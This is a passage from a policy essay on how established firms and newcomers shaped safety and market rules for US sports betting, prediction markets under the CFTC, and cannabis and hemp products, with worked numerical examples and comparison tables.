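| Compulsory deposit limits | Business from the heaviest losers | 0 |

An invented example shows why the last few rows matter so much to operators. Suppose a sportsbook has 1,000 customers. Fifty lose $4,000 a year each and the other 950 lose $100 each, so its annual revenue is $295,000. Age checks at $1 per customer would cost it $1,000. A compulsory limit that halved the losses of the top fifty would cost it $100,000 a year, about a third of its revenue.

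A sportsbook a hundred times as large, with the same mix of customers, would also lose a third, so large firms resist this kind of rule in Macedoni and Weinberger's model.

Cost explains only part of which rules were adopted. Most jurisdictions set a minimum age of 21, which excludes many eager customers. No jurisdiction required operators to use the experiences of former problem gamblers in staff training, though this would cost very little. The council acknowledges that it wrote some of its standards as advice to companies rather than as model laws, so legislators had less reason to copy those.

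Another explanation is that states borrowed from their casino laws, many of which already set a minimum age of 21 and provided for a self-exclusion list, but did not make deposit limits compulsory. This gives some support to the idea that when established firms enter a new industry, the rules of their old industry are applied there too. However, legislatures would probably have borrowed from casino law even if DraftKings and FanDuel had been the only entrants.

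### How far to trust the scorecard

Vixio looked only at published rules. In some states, the regulator requires each operator to write its own internal controls and then approves them in private. Arizona, for example, tells operators to submit procedures "to mitigate problem gambling" but leaves the content to them. Vixio records the matter as not expressly covered, though the approved procedures may be strict.

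This probably makes some states look worse than they are. In Florida, only the Seminole Tribe offers online betting, and Vixio could see the tribe's agreement with the state but not its detailed regulations. Delaware, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, which each had a single online operator in 2024, were also in the lowest group. A state with one operator can put conditions in a contract instead of a regulation.

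The total also gives every standard the same weight, so a compulsory deposit limit would count only as much as an annual review of company policy. It leaves out enforcement. The study did not cover lobbying, so we cannot tell from it whether a rule is missing because operators fought it or because nobody proposed it.

Some practices have since changed without a change in the law. DraftKings stopped taking credit cards in August 2025. That November, after prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers with rigging pitches for gamblers, Major League Baseball and the main sportsbooks agreed to cap bets on a single pitch at $200. Both commitments are voluntary, so the companies could drop them. The baseball agreement protects the sport and the sportsbooks from cheats, which costs them less than protecting customers from losing too much.

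### What the industry lobbied for

A New York Times investigation published in November 2022 described betting lobbyists entertaining Kansas legislators with whisky and cigars shortly before the legislature voted on legalisation. The final law taxed operators' revenue at 10 per cent, less than the state's House had first proposed, and let them deduct the free bets they gave to customers.

That deduction can matter more than the tax rate. Suppose an operator wins $10 million from its customers and gives away $8 million in free bets. At a 10 per cent rate, it would owe $1 million without the deduction and $200,000 with it. The state therefore helps pay for promotions that attract new bettors. Kansas was also among the eleven jurisdictions with the fewest of the council's standards, but its tax break is separate from its safety rules and may have a different cause.

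Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, looked for direct evidence on safety rules in hearing transcripts and in the comments that companies sent to regulators. It reports that the industry opposed six kinds of protection:

- rules and disclosures for advertising
- limits on marketing that appeals to children and young people
- a minimum age of 21 for daily fantasy sports
- bans on certain "prop bets", which are bets on details of a game, such as one player's statistics
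- more safeguards inside the apps
- limits on bonuses and other financial inducements

Several of these protections are also rare in state rules. Operators may have kept them out, but their rarity is weak evidence of this because most possible rules are missing from most states, with or without lobbying. Campaign for Accountability opposes the industry and looked specifically for cases of opposition, so we can't infer from its examples how often operators accepted a safeguard or tried and failed to block one. A better test would be to take every draft rule that contained one of these protections and check whether regulators removed the protection more often after operators objected.

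We also can't attribute the lobbying to established firms specifically. DraftKings and FanDuel, the newcomers, belong to the same lobbying group as the casino-backed BetMGM, the Sports Betting Alliance. They all stand to lose money from limits on deposits and bonuses, so newcomers and casino companies have little reason to disagree about those rules.

### The industry's reply

Operators answer that strict limits and advertising bans would drive customers back to illegal websites abroad, which may not check ages or offer help with addiction.

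The evidence on this is mixed at best. Campaign for Accountability cites a Massachusetts survey in which the share of monthly gamblers who bet illegally did not change in the first year of legal online betting. It also cites an estimate, paid for by the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, that illegal gambling revenue in the United States fell by $1.1 billion over a year in which legal revenue rose by $4.6 billion. If both numbers are right, customers who left illegal sites account for less than a quarter of the growth. But the illegal market might have grown without legalisation, in which case the true share would be higher.

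Most of the new betting seems to add to existing gambling rather than replace it, which makes the missing safeguards more important. Americans wagered about $13 billion with legal sportsbooks in 2019 and more than $148 billion in 2024. A 2024 working paper from two California universities linked legalisation to more bankruptcies and debt collection, with larger effects in states that allowed online betting. Calls to Virginia's gambling helpline more than doubled in 2021, the state's first year of legal online betting. But sportsbooks must often print the helpline number in their advertisements, and the National Council on Problem Gambling warns that this could explain part of the rise.

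In September 2024 two Democrats, Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal, introduced a federal bill, the SAFE Bet Act, that would impose several of the rules the states had not adopted. It would ban credit-card deposits and betting advertisements during live games, limit customers to five deposits a day, and require a sportsbook to check whether a customer could afford to bet more than $1,000 in a day.

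The American Gaming Association objected that a federal law would override the regulatory systems states have already built to suit local conditions. It added that legal operators protect people from illegal bookmakers. The first objection would be more persuasive if the states had considered these protections and rejected them on the evidence, but the scorecard shows only that they lack them. The second is most plausible for deposit limits and affordability checks, because someone they stop from betting $5,000 tonight has a good reason to go to an illegal site. A credit-card ban seems less likely to send many people to illegal sites if they also have a debit card.

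### DraftKings, FanDuel and the newer fantasy companies

The large sportsbooks resisted rules for themselves but asked regulators to be stricter with newer rivals such as PrizePicks and Underdog. Both offer pick'em, a form of fantasy sports in which a customer chooses two or more athletes and predicts whether each will do better or worse than a stated number, such as 25 points in a basketball game. If all the predictions are right, the company pays a fixed multiple of the stake.

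Pick'em contests look very much like combinations of prop bets, but the companies that ran them called them games of skill. They offered them without a sportsbook licence in states where sports betting was illegal, often to customers as young as 18.

In 2023 FanDuel's president told a meeting of state legislators that some companies were running illegal sportsbooks while posing as fantasy operators. Regulators in several states ordered pick'em companies to stop, and Michigan and New York adopted rules against contests that imitate prop bets. In December 2024 Senators Mike Lee and Peter Welch asked federal antitrust agencies to investigate whether DraftKings and FanDuel had worked together to drive out the fantasy companies. The request is an allegation, and the two companies had the right to ask regulators to apply the law.

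DraftKings and FanDuel had been on the other side of this argument in 2015, when New York's attorney general called their fantasy contests illegal gambling and they replied that the contests were games of skill. They could fairly say that those contests differed from pick'em games, because customers competed against each other for a prize rather than against the company. DraftKings later launched its own pick'em game, Pick6, in which customers also compete against each other.

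The rules the large firms asked for would benefit them, but would also strengthen customer protection. A pick'em customer who moves to a licensed sportsbook gets an age check, access to self-exclusion and any other protections the state requires. The large firms would pay nothing extra because they already held licences.

A simple test of their motives is whether they also supported a minimum age of 21 for every fantasy contest, including their own. Campaign for Accountability lists that age limit among the measures the gambling industry opposed.

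The effort does not seem to have eliminated the newer companies. In late 2026, PrizePicks had 16 per cent of recent downloads among betting and prediction apps, more than DraftKings or FanDuel (Sieroty, 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*).

### Prediction markets

By then, prediction markets had become a larger problem for all these companies. Customers on these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. For example, a customer who buys 100 contracts on a team to win at 60 cents each would pay $60 and receive $100 if the team wins, before fees. A sportsbook could offer the same bet.

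Sportsbooks and exchanges differ mainly in who takes the other side of a bet. A sportsbook sets the odds and profits when its customers lose, whereas an exchange matches buyers with sellers and charges a fee whoever wins. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) relies partly on this difference to distinguish event contracts from gambling. It also argues that the contracts' prices give the public useful forecasts and that businesses can use them to protect themselves against losses. An exchange has less reason than a sportsbook to encourage its worst traders in particular, but it still earns more when people trade more.

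Event contracts come under the CFTC because federal law gives the agency "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures and swaps, and the definition of a swap includes some contracts that depend on whether an event occurs. If sports contracts are swaps, a company can sell them in all fifty states without getting a state betting licence, paying state betting taxes or following state safety rules.

In 2010 Congress let the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity, if they are also contrary to the public interest. The law firm Cahill explains that the CFTC's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them or requiring the public-interest test. However, exchanges do not need permission before they list a new contract. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* traces this to a 2000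 law, before which an exchange had to show that trading would not be against the public interest.

Kalshi, a newcomer that runs a federally regulated exchange, began listing sports contracts in January 2025. They made up 91 per cent of its volume at the start of 2026, but their share fell to 58 per cent by November as contracts on other subjects grew faster.

### From a ban to a permit

In May 2024 the CFTC proposed to make the ban on gaming contracts explicit. It withdrew the proposal on 4 February 2026, under a new chairman, Michael Selig, and on 10 June it proposed almost the opposite.

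According to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*, the June proposal defined gaming as any activity that people do for recreation or entertainment, under rules, with measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. That includes both football and roulette. But a gaming contract would no longer be automatically illegal. The CFTC would have to decide whether it was against the public interest, based on how useful its price was, how easily someone could manipulate it, and whether the exchange could police it.

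On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved the final rule, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. Under the rule, as Kalshi's lawyer summarised it in a letter quoted by Sieroty, contracts on the overall results of professional and college games are unlikely to be against the public interest if the exchange watches for manipulation, bars certain people from trading and works with the sport's governing body. Contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, school sport and single actions by particular players are against the public interest. The rule also prohibits contracts on casino games of chance.

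The exchanges gave up little under these prohibitions. The trade publication InGame noted that prediction markets had mostly not listed the contracts the June version would ban, and that state regulators generally ban them already. The prohibitions also address cheating more than addiction. A single player can miss a shot on purpose or fake an injury, so a small bribe may be enough to fix a contract on either. The rule does not help someone who loses $4,000 a year betting on the results of ordinary games.

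Another weakness of the proposal, according to KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026), was that a contract could trade for some time before the CFTC decided it was against the public interest. If the contract was on a single game, the game might be over by then.

The stricter part of the CFTC's plan is a separate proposal of 3 December. According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, it would restrict advertising, undisclosed paid promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, the display of prices as bookmakers' odds, and funding by credit card. The proposal is open for public comment, so it is not yet binding.

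| Protection | State rules for sportsbooks, June 2024 | CFTC rules for prediction markets, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on injuries | Generally banned | Against the public interest under the final rule |
| Credit cards | Banned in 6 of 31 jurisdictions | Proposed restriction |
| "Risk-free" promotions | Restricted in about a third | Proposed restriction |
| Minimum age | 21 in most | Kalshi accepts customers from 18 |

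The CFTC is the more permissive regulator, but its proposal, if adopted, would restrict credit cards and "risk-free" offers nationwide, which most states had not done for sportsbooks. State rules are still stronger on age limits and on self-exclusion lists, which nearly all states provide.

The CFTC's change of direction is hard to credit to established firms. A newcomer opened the market, and the agency changed its position after a change of administration, as the SEC had done with crypto funds. Kalshi also had political connections, since Donald Trump Jr. became an adviser to the company in January 2025. Brokers and sportsbooks were already selling event contracts when the CFTC dropped the ban, which may have made the ban harder to defend, but it is not clear that the new chairman needed persuading.

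### Who has opposed the CFTC

States object that the CFTC is taking away a power that belongs to them. In a letter of 27 July 2026, Ohio and 43 other states argued that the agency had no authority to adopt its proposal, and that the proposal was arbitrary in any case (Ohio Attorney General 2026). The signatories include Utah, which allows no gambling, and Nevada, which depends on it. Some states want to keep out betting they never legalised, and others also have tax revenue to protect.

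In October the CFTC went further, adopting a rule that excludes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposing another that would write event contracts into it, according to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026). The exclusion addresses a problem created by the CFTC's own argument. If a contract on a football game is a swap, an ordinary football bet might be one too. Federal law generally forbids selling swaps to the public except on a registered exchange, so without the exclusion every sportsbook in the country could have been breaking the law.

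The same month, states, the NFL and others asked the Supreme Court to take up the question, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026).

The lower courts are divided. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against Kalshi twice in 2026. It held that Kalshi's sports contracts were bets, not swaps, which allowed Nevada to enforce its gambling rules. It also held that two Californian tribes would probably succeed in arguing that the contracts broke the federal law on tribal gaming. The CFTC instead quotes the appeals court in Philadelphia, which wrote that Congress created the agency to end a patchwork of state rules.

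Kalshi now argues that the final rule makes the Nevada decision moot. The judges had relied heavily on the CFTC's old ban on gaming contracts, and had said their reading would apply until the agency changed it. The argument is a good response to that part of the court's reasoning, but it does not rebut the finding that the contracts are not swaps, because an agency cannot settle the meaning of a statute by changing its own rule. The tribal case rests on a different statute.

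### How sportsbooks, exchanges and brokers responded

In November 2025, DraftKings and FanDuel left the American Gaming Association, which opposes sports contracts on prediction markets. Each launched its own prediction market the next month, FanDuel in partnership with CME Group, the futures exchange company whose surveillance had been important to the bitcoin funds.

The casino companies had more to lose by following DraftKings and FanDuel into such contracts. Nevada's regulators warned that offering them could count against a company's gambling licence. MGM and Caesars own casinos in Nevada, while DraftKings and FanDuel ran no online sportsbooks there and could give up on the state more easily. The older companies ended up defending state regulation, as the reputation argument would predict, but the threat to their most valuable licences explains this just as well.

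Brokers already had the customers and the federal registration needed to sell event contracts, and Robinhood became one of the largest distributors. It may now face tighter marketing rules. Gayed reports that on the day of the final rule, Robinhood's shares were down about 4 per cent by midday and DraftKings' were up 1.3 per cent, while the wider market fell 1.2 per cent. Gayed's interpretation is that investors were weighing the new legal security against the limits on advertising. The share movements are weak evidence for this, because the two announcements came a day apart and share prices move by that much for many reasons.

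Sieroty cites an estimate by Chad Beynon, an analyst at the bank Macquarie, that customers traded $18.8 billion of sports contracts in November 2026, slightly more than the $18.1 billion they bet with online sportsbooks. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a trader who buys a contract, sells it at half-time and buys another adds to the volume each time, while most people place a sports bet once and wait. Even so, the volume of sports contracts had nearly quadrupled in a year. DraftKings' prediction market handled $872 million that month, while Kalshi handled $20.1 billion across all subjects.

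### What happens to state rules when firms can choose a regulator

A state's rules can protect fewer people over time even if their wording stays the same. Suppose a state has a million online bettors and bans credit-card deposits. If 400,000 of them move to prediction markets that accept credit cards, the ban covers only 60 per cent of the people it used to protect.

Illegal websites have always caused some of this leakage. But prediction markets are easier to find, since they can advertise on television and appear in the main app stores, and customers have less reason to fear that they will keep their money. A legislator considering compulsory deposit limits must now expect more of the heaviest bettors to leave. The industry's old warning about driving customers away has become more plausible, partly because DraftKings and FanDuel offer prediction markets themselves.

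Companies have a reason to encourage customers to switch to prediction markets. Suppose a sportsbook earns $100 million a year in a state, pays 20 per cent of it in tax, and spends $5 million on the state's safety rules. It keeps $75 million. If the same customers would bring in $80 million on its prediction market, where it pays neither cost, it should still prefer them to switch.

In this example, most of the incentive comes from the tax. If the state abolished only the safety rules, the company would keep $80 million and would not care which product its customers used. If the state abolished only the tax, the company would keep $95 million and would want customers to stay with the sportsbook. A state that wants to keep its bettors would do better to cut the tax than to weaken its protections, although that may be harder for a state that relies on the revenue. A compulsory deposit limit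 would change the calculation, because it could cost the company far more than $5 million.

States can also try to bring the prediction markets back under their own rules, which is the aim of most of the lawsuits. If the Supreme Court takes the case and sides with the states, exchanges would probably need state licences to offer sports contracts, and state rules would cover their customers too. If it sides with the CFTC, the safety of a large part of American sports betting will depend on a federal agency with little experience of addiction. The proposal of 3 December would then matter more than any of the 31 state rulebooks. The sportsbooks, brokers and exchanges it covers can all comment before the CFTC decides how much of it to keep.

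## Cannabis: what tobacco and alcohol companies sought and what they got

Tobacco companies studied cannabis for nearly fifty years before one bought a large stake in a cannabis company. Lawsuits over smoking forced them to release their internal papers, which fill an archive of more than 80 million pages. For *Waiting for the Opportune Moment* (2014), Barry, Hiilamo and Glantz searched the archive for words such as "marijuana", "reefer" and "hashish". They then looked up people whose names kept appearing and read the documents filed next to relevant ones, collecting about 700 documents in all.

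In 1969 a chemist at the University of Virginia who worked with Philip Morris told the company that cannabis would probably become legal, and that the first firm to sell a way of smoking it would capture the market. That autumn Philip Morris offered to analyse cannabis smoke for the US Justice Department, on condition that its name stayed secret. A memo to Philip Morris's senior managers then described the analysis as the department's request. The company's president opposed cannabis use but wanted to examine "a potential competition" and "a possible product". British American Tobacco's scientific adviser drew up a research plan for cannabis cigarettes in 1970. In 1972 a secret planning paper at RJ Reynolds put the chance of legalisation by 1980 at 15 per cent, higher than the chance it gave a cure for lung cancer.

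In public the companies denied any interest. Philip Morris's chief executive declared in 1971 that it had neither discussed nor planned selling cannabis.

These documents show companies trying to predict the law, and Barry and colleagues found no sign that they were important supporters of legalisation. A 1978 forecast for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson predicted that angry shareholders would keep several companies out of the cannabis business for a while after legalisation. This fits the suspicion that established firms enter once they can predict the rules. But the lack of lobbying records is weak evidence that the companies didn't lobby. The lawsuits concerned smoking, so the companies had little reason to hand over documents about cannabis. Their lawyers also withheld some files, and the search found nothing relevant dated after 1998.

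### Canada wrote most of its rules first

Canada began legal sales to adults on 17 October 2018. The order of events there is unusually clear.

| Date | Rules | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | A government task force recommends plain packaging, tobacco-style advertising limits and a THC cap for edibles | |
| April 2017 | The government introduces the Cannabis Act | |
| October 2017 | | Constellation Brands agrees to buy 9.9% of Canopy Growth |
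| June–July 2018 | Parliament passes the act, and the government publishes its packaging rules | |
| August 2018 | | Constellation agrees to invest nearly $4 billion more, for a total of 38% |
| December 2018 | Health Canada proposes a cap of 10 mg of THC per package of edibles | Altria agrees to pay $1.8 billion for 45% of Cronos |
| October 2019 | The edibles cap takes effect | |

THC (tetrahydrocannabinol) is the main compound in cannabis that makes people high. Canopy and Cronos were new Canadian cannabis companies. Altria, which owns Philip Morris's US business, makes Marlboro cigarettes, and Constellation sells Corona beer in the United States.

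These investments cannot have caused the limits on advertising and packaging. The act restricted celebrity endorsements, sponsorship and advertising that links cannabis with glamour, and the government introduced it six months before Constellation bought its first shares. Constellation bought most of its stake after the packaging rules were public.

The edibles cap is less clear-cut, because Health Canada chose the figure after Constellation had entered. If Constellation lobbied for a generous limit, it failed, since Canada's cap of 10 mg per package is a tenth of Colorado's. The same regulations barred packaging that associates a cannabis product with alcohol, so Canopy could not sell a Corona cannabis drink. Canada had ruled out much of the brand-building that brewers and cigarette companies do best.

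Canada has since relaxed some details of its rules. In December 2022 it raised the amount of cannabis drink an adult may carry in public from about five standard cans to 48. The change helped companies such as Canopy that had invested in drinks, although the old limit was odd because its formula counted the weight of the liquid. An expert panel that reviewed the act in 2024 recommended keeping the 10 mg cap.

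The investments went badly. Legal shops opened slowly, illegal sellers kept many of their customers, and licensed growers produced far more than they could sell. Altria gave up its option to take majority control of Cronos in December 2022, and Morningstar's *Altria Group Inc* now puts Altria's stake at 41 per cent. Constellation wrote off most of what it had spent on Canopy. In 2024 it exchanged its holding for non-voting shares, and its representatives left Canopy's board.

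### The coalition that tobacco and alcohol companies founded

Both companies had also hoped that the United States would legalise cannabis. In March 2021 they helped launch the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education, and Regulation (CPEAR). Its other founding members include the brewer Molson Coors, the security company Brink's, an insurance brokers' association and the National Association of Convenience Stores (NACS) (CPEAR, 2024). *Pennsylvania's Farm-To-Table Cannabis Bill, Big Tobacco VS. Illicit Market And More* (Rodriguez) also names the tobacco company Reynolds American as a supporter. CPEAR's first director, Andrew Freedman, had run Colorado's legalisation programme.

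MJBizDaily's *New marijuana group, including tobacco and alcohol firms, pushes for reform* (2021) reported that the coalition's members saw legalisation as inevitable and wanted to shape the national rules that would follow. According to Cannabis Business Executive (2021), the coalition planned to work on preventing use by young people, on minority access to the industry, and on national standards for product testing and pesticides.

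National testing standards would be real safety rules. Cannabis is illegal under federal law, so each state sets its own pesticide limits, and a product that fails in one state may pass in another. A single standard would also suit a company that hopes to sell in every state.

The coalition has promoted the STATES 2.0 Act more than any other bill. As CNW420 (2024) describes it, the act would end federal enforcement against cannabis businesses in states that allow them. It would also let those states trade cannabis with one another. When three members of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025, CPEAR (2025) welcomed it as a solution that would not legalise cannabis nationwide. Each state would still decide whether to allow cannabis and, for the most part, on what terms, so customers' protection would still depend on where they lived.

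A system led by the states could still include strong national protections. *BUZZ Cannabis Newsletter January Edition 2026*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, summarises a proposal that would keep states as the main regulators but add national standards for product safety, marketing and sales to young people.

Trade between states would benefit any national company, including the large chains that started in cannabis. A company that sells in 20 states must now grow cannabis in all 20. If each site has fixed costs of $5 million a year, the company pays $100 million a year. With free trade between states, it could supply the whole country from two sites and save $90 million a year, less the cost of transport. A grower with one site in one state would save nothing and face new competitors.

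### What the coalition's critics say

The Drug Policy Alliance, which had campaigned for legalisation for years, objected to the coalition within weeks of its launch. Its director, Kassandra Frederique, accused the backers of an "abysmal track record of using predatory tactics to sell their products", according to MJBizDaily's *Activist groups criticize new tobacco, alcohol-funded cannabis coalition*. She added that alcohol and tobacco companies often target the communities of colour that suffered most under prohibition.

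In 2025 the coalition published a poll in which 70 per cent of registered voters supported federal reform and 61 per cent supported the STATES 2.0 Act. Damian Fagon of the Parabola Center, which opposes corporate control of cannabis, called this an attempt to steer a popular cause in a less popular direction. Fagon compared the coalition to "Get Government Off Our Back", a supposedly grassroots group that RJ Reynolds secretly funded in 1994 to keep the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the coalition names its corporate members.

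Shanita Penny replied for the coalition in *Federal Cannabis Reform Deserves Better Than Political Theater*, arguing that the bill had support from both parties and that opposing every imperfect proposal was counterproductive. Her point about tactics is fair, since the critics' preferred bills have also failed, but it does not address the worry about who would write the rules after legalisation. The critics, however, cannot point to a federal safety rule that the coalition has weakened, because Congress has not passed the bill.

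### Colorado's newcomers did their own lobbying

States have written most of the rules that American cannabis companies follow. In *Cannabis industry lobbying in the Colorado state legislature in fiscal years 2010–2021*, Rotering and Apollonio (2022) used the reports that lobbyists must file with the state to identify 89 cannabis businesses and related groups. These organizations spent $7.3 million lobbying on 367 bills, and their yearly spending rose from about $109,000 in 2010 to $1.5 million in 2019.

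These groups opposed limits on potency and a bill that would have banned cannabis shops from advertising to pregnant women and required the shops to display a health warning. Nearly all of the groups were newcomers, so cannabis companies evidently resist safety rules that would reduce sales even without a cigarette maker's influence.

One lobbying firm, Axiom Strategies, represented cannabis groups as well as Altria, Reynolds American and the state's wine and spirits wholesalers. A shared lobbyist makes cooperation easier but does not prove that it happened. Tobacco companies and cannabis groups came closest to a joint campaign over a 2019 bill to tighten the state's smoke-free law and extend it to vaping. Altria and two cannabis trade groups tried to amend the bill, and Reynolds opposed it. One cannabis company dropped its opposition two days after legislators exempted cannabis retailers.

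The same year, Colorado allowed publicly traded companies to own cannabis businesses. All 14 of the bill's registered supporters were cannabis businesses or lobbying agencies with ties to them. Many newcomers wanted outside investors, so in Colorado they helped change the law to let large companies in.

### Potency caps and licence caps

That ownership law was a market rule. People often discuss such rules together with potency limits as "cannabis regulation", but they protect different people.

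Suppose a state has 200 shops selling packets of sweets with 100 mg of THC each. If it limits each packet to 10 mg, a child who finds one and eats it all gets a tenth as much THC. If it halves the number of shops instead, each packet stays just as strong. Prices may rise, which could reduce use a little, and inspectors have fewer shops to visit, but the change most clearly benefits the 100 owners who keep their licences.

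| Rule | Type | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's 10 mg cap on edibles | Safety | The dose in a package |
| Vermont's cap of 30% THC in cannabis flower | Safety | The strength of what people smoke |
| Colorado's 2019 ownership law | Market | Who may invest |
| Oklahoma's proposed cap of 2,500 growing licences | Market | How many growers may compete |

The Oklahoma bill would not reduce the number of growers. Holland & Hart's *BUZZ Cannabis Newsletter March Edition 2026* reports that the state had 2,164 licensed medical growers when the bill reached its Senate, so the cap left room for another 336 before it would protect existing growers from new competitors.

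A potency cap can also favor large firms, since a small producer may struggle to pay for new recipes and tests. But it cuts sales of strong products for firms of every size, which helps explain why the industry in Colorado fought such limits.

### Hemp and the fight over THC drinks

The largest change in federal safety rules, the legalisation of hemp in 2018, was not part of the coalition's programme. Congress defined hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3 per cent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Legislators were thinking mainly of fibre and of CBD, a compound that does not make people high. But because the limit is a proportion of weight, a 50-gram chocolate bar could contain 150 mg of THC, more than Colorado allows in a package from a licensed cannabis shop. Manufacturers soon sold such sweets and drinks in ordinary shops, with no federal minimum age or compulsory tests.

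In November 2025 Congress closed the gap with a provision in the bill that ended a government shutdown (PBS News, *What to know about the looming federal ban on THC-infused drinks*, 2025). The provision limits THC to 0.4 mg per container, which amounts to a ban on intoxicating products.

| Law or bill | Most THC in one package |
|---|---|
| Hemp law of 2018 | No fixed amount; 150 mg in a 50 g bar |
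| Colorado's cannabis shops | 100 mg |
| Hemp bill before Congress, default limit | 30 mg |
| Canada | 10 mg |
| Hemp law of November 2025 | 0.4 mg |

The ban was due to begin a year later, but on 2 September 2026 President Trump signed a delay of most of it until 11 December (Hasse 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). One part took effect on 12 November, and it bars producers from selling hemp products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot make naturally (Angell 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*).

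Alcohol companies disagreed about the ban. In November 2025 five associations of alcohol producers, including the Beer Institute and the Distilled Spirits Council, urged senators to keep it in the bill. Major alcohol retailers and wholesalers formed the Beverage Alcohol Merchants Coalition to ask Congress to delay the ban and adopt rules modelled on those for alcohol, according to Holland & Hart's *BUZZ Cannabis Newsletter February Edition 2026*.

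Most of the difference between alcohol producers and wholesalers comes from how they make money. Hemp drinks reach shops largely through the three-tier system, in which alcohol producers sell to wholesalers, who sell to retailers. Shanken News Daily's *Hemp THC Drinks Get One-Month Reprieve* (2026) reports that the category grew by 133 per cent in 2025. If a customer buys a case of hemp drinks instead of a case of beer, the brewer loses a sale, but the wholesaler still handles a case and may earn more on it.

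Like the banks that opposed stablecoin rewards, the brewers want to stop a rival product. Their support for the ban is therefore poor evidence about whether hemp drinks are safe, and so is the wholesalers' support for legal sales.

Other companies also followed their interests. DoorDash, the delivery company, lobbied to keep hemp THC products legal so that it could continue delivering them. Licensed cannabis companies had reason to want the ban, because hemp sellers avoided the taxes and testing costs that licensed companies paid, but some of them had started selling hemp products themselves. Hemp farmers from 13 states asked Congress in December to replace the ban with regulation (Angell (2026), in *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban*).

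The main alternative to the ban is a bill that would put hemp products under the FDA. It would set federal standards for testing, labelling and packaging, and require manufacturers to register their facilities. Unless the FDA chose other limits, a serving could contain up to 5 mg of THC and a package up to 30 mg. The bill would be much weaker on paper than the ban, but much stronger than the rules between 2018 and 2026. Whether the bill or the ban would protect people better depends on how many customers would turn to illegal products under the ban, and on whether the government would pay for enough inspectors to enforce either law.

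Barry and Glantz (2016), in *A Public Health Framework for Legalized Retail Marijuana*, oppose modelling cannabis rules on alcohol rules because they argue that US alcohol policy puts business interests before public health. They would treat cannabis like tobacco, keeping it legal while the government works to reduce demand. Wholesalers would have little reason to support reducing demand.

### Rescheduling

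Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Cannabis has been in Schedule I, the strictest, alongside heroin. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved two groups of cannabis products to Schedule III: FDA-approved products and those sold under a state medical licence. It acted on an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025.

Cannabis companies wanted the move to Schedule III mainly because of tax. A business that sells a Schedule I drug can deduct the cost of its goods from its taxable income, but not its rent, wages or advertising. For example, a medical dispensary with sales of $10 million, goods that cost $5 million and other expenses of $4 million makes $1 million before tax. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, it used to owe $1.05 million, more than its entire profit. Under Schedule III it owes $210,000.

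The tax relief does not depend on how strong or pure the dispensary's products are. Schedule III carries the safety rules for prescription drugs, and businesses must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to benefit. By November the agency was rejecting applicants in several states. Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that the requirements make sense for pharmaceuticals but fit state cannabis markets badly.

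The DEA has not yet decided whether to also reschedule all other cannabis, including what people buy for recreation. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) lists transcripts for eleven days of hearings on the question. In October the judge refused opponents' request to reopen the hearing (NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026)). Both sides then filed their final briefs (Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026)), and the judge has not yet issued a recommendation.

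Newcomers such as Trulieve and Curaleaf, now large cannabis chains, campaigned hard for rescheduling. Altria and the brewers had less to gain because they ran no dispensaries and so did not pay the extra tax.

### Why the entry stayed shallow

Neither Altria nor Constellation has sold cannabis in the United States. Federal law made that too risky for listed companies that rely on banks, so both bought minority stakes in Canadian cannabis companies and waited. Altria's stake in Cronos was modest by its own standards. In the same month, Fortune reported, it paid $12.8 billion for part of the vaping company Juul, about seven times what it paid for the Cronos stake.

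The feared takeover of legal cannabis by tobacco companies has therefore not happened so far, but these companies have also not had the freedom to manufacture and advertise that Barry and colleagues warned about. Canada restricted the advertising, and the United States kept the companies out.

Well-known members and years of lobbying were not enough for the coalition to get the bill through Congress. We can learn little from this about how much influence large firms have, because a company with a small stake has little reason to spend heavily. By Olson's reasoning, Altria should fight much harder over cigarettes, which provide most of its income, than over a Canadian investment that has lost money. If federal law allowed it to sell cannabis in every convenience store, it would probably lobby differently.

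State lobbying may be more informative. Altria registered to lobby on cannabis sales in Virginia in 2021, the first state where it did so. It told NACS that it supported federal legalisation "under an appropriate regulatory framework". Researchers could compare what Altria asked for in Virginia with the rules the state wrote, and with the rules in similar states where it did not lobby.

Hemp drinks may provide a better case within a year or two. Alcohol wholesalers and retailers already sell them in large quantities, so they are more deeply involved than Altria ever was, and they have told Congress which system they want. If Congress replaces the ban with regulation, it will matter whether the law keeps the potency cap and compulsory tests or adopts only the parts of alcohol law that guarantee wholesalers a role in distribution.

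## Tobacco, vaping and data protection: whether rules that favour large firms still protect the public

Before its unsuccessful cannabis investment, Altria helped to pass a law that mattered far more to its main business. In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. Altria's subsidiary Philip Morris, which made about half the cigarettes sold in the United States, supported the bill, as did the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the industry's main opponents. Critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, and the next two largest cigarette companies, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it.

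The critics may have been right that the act favoured Marlboro. But it could still have protected the public.

### Why Philip Morris supported the 2009 act

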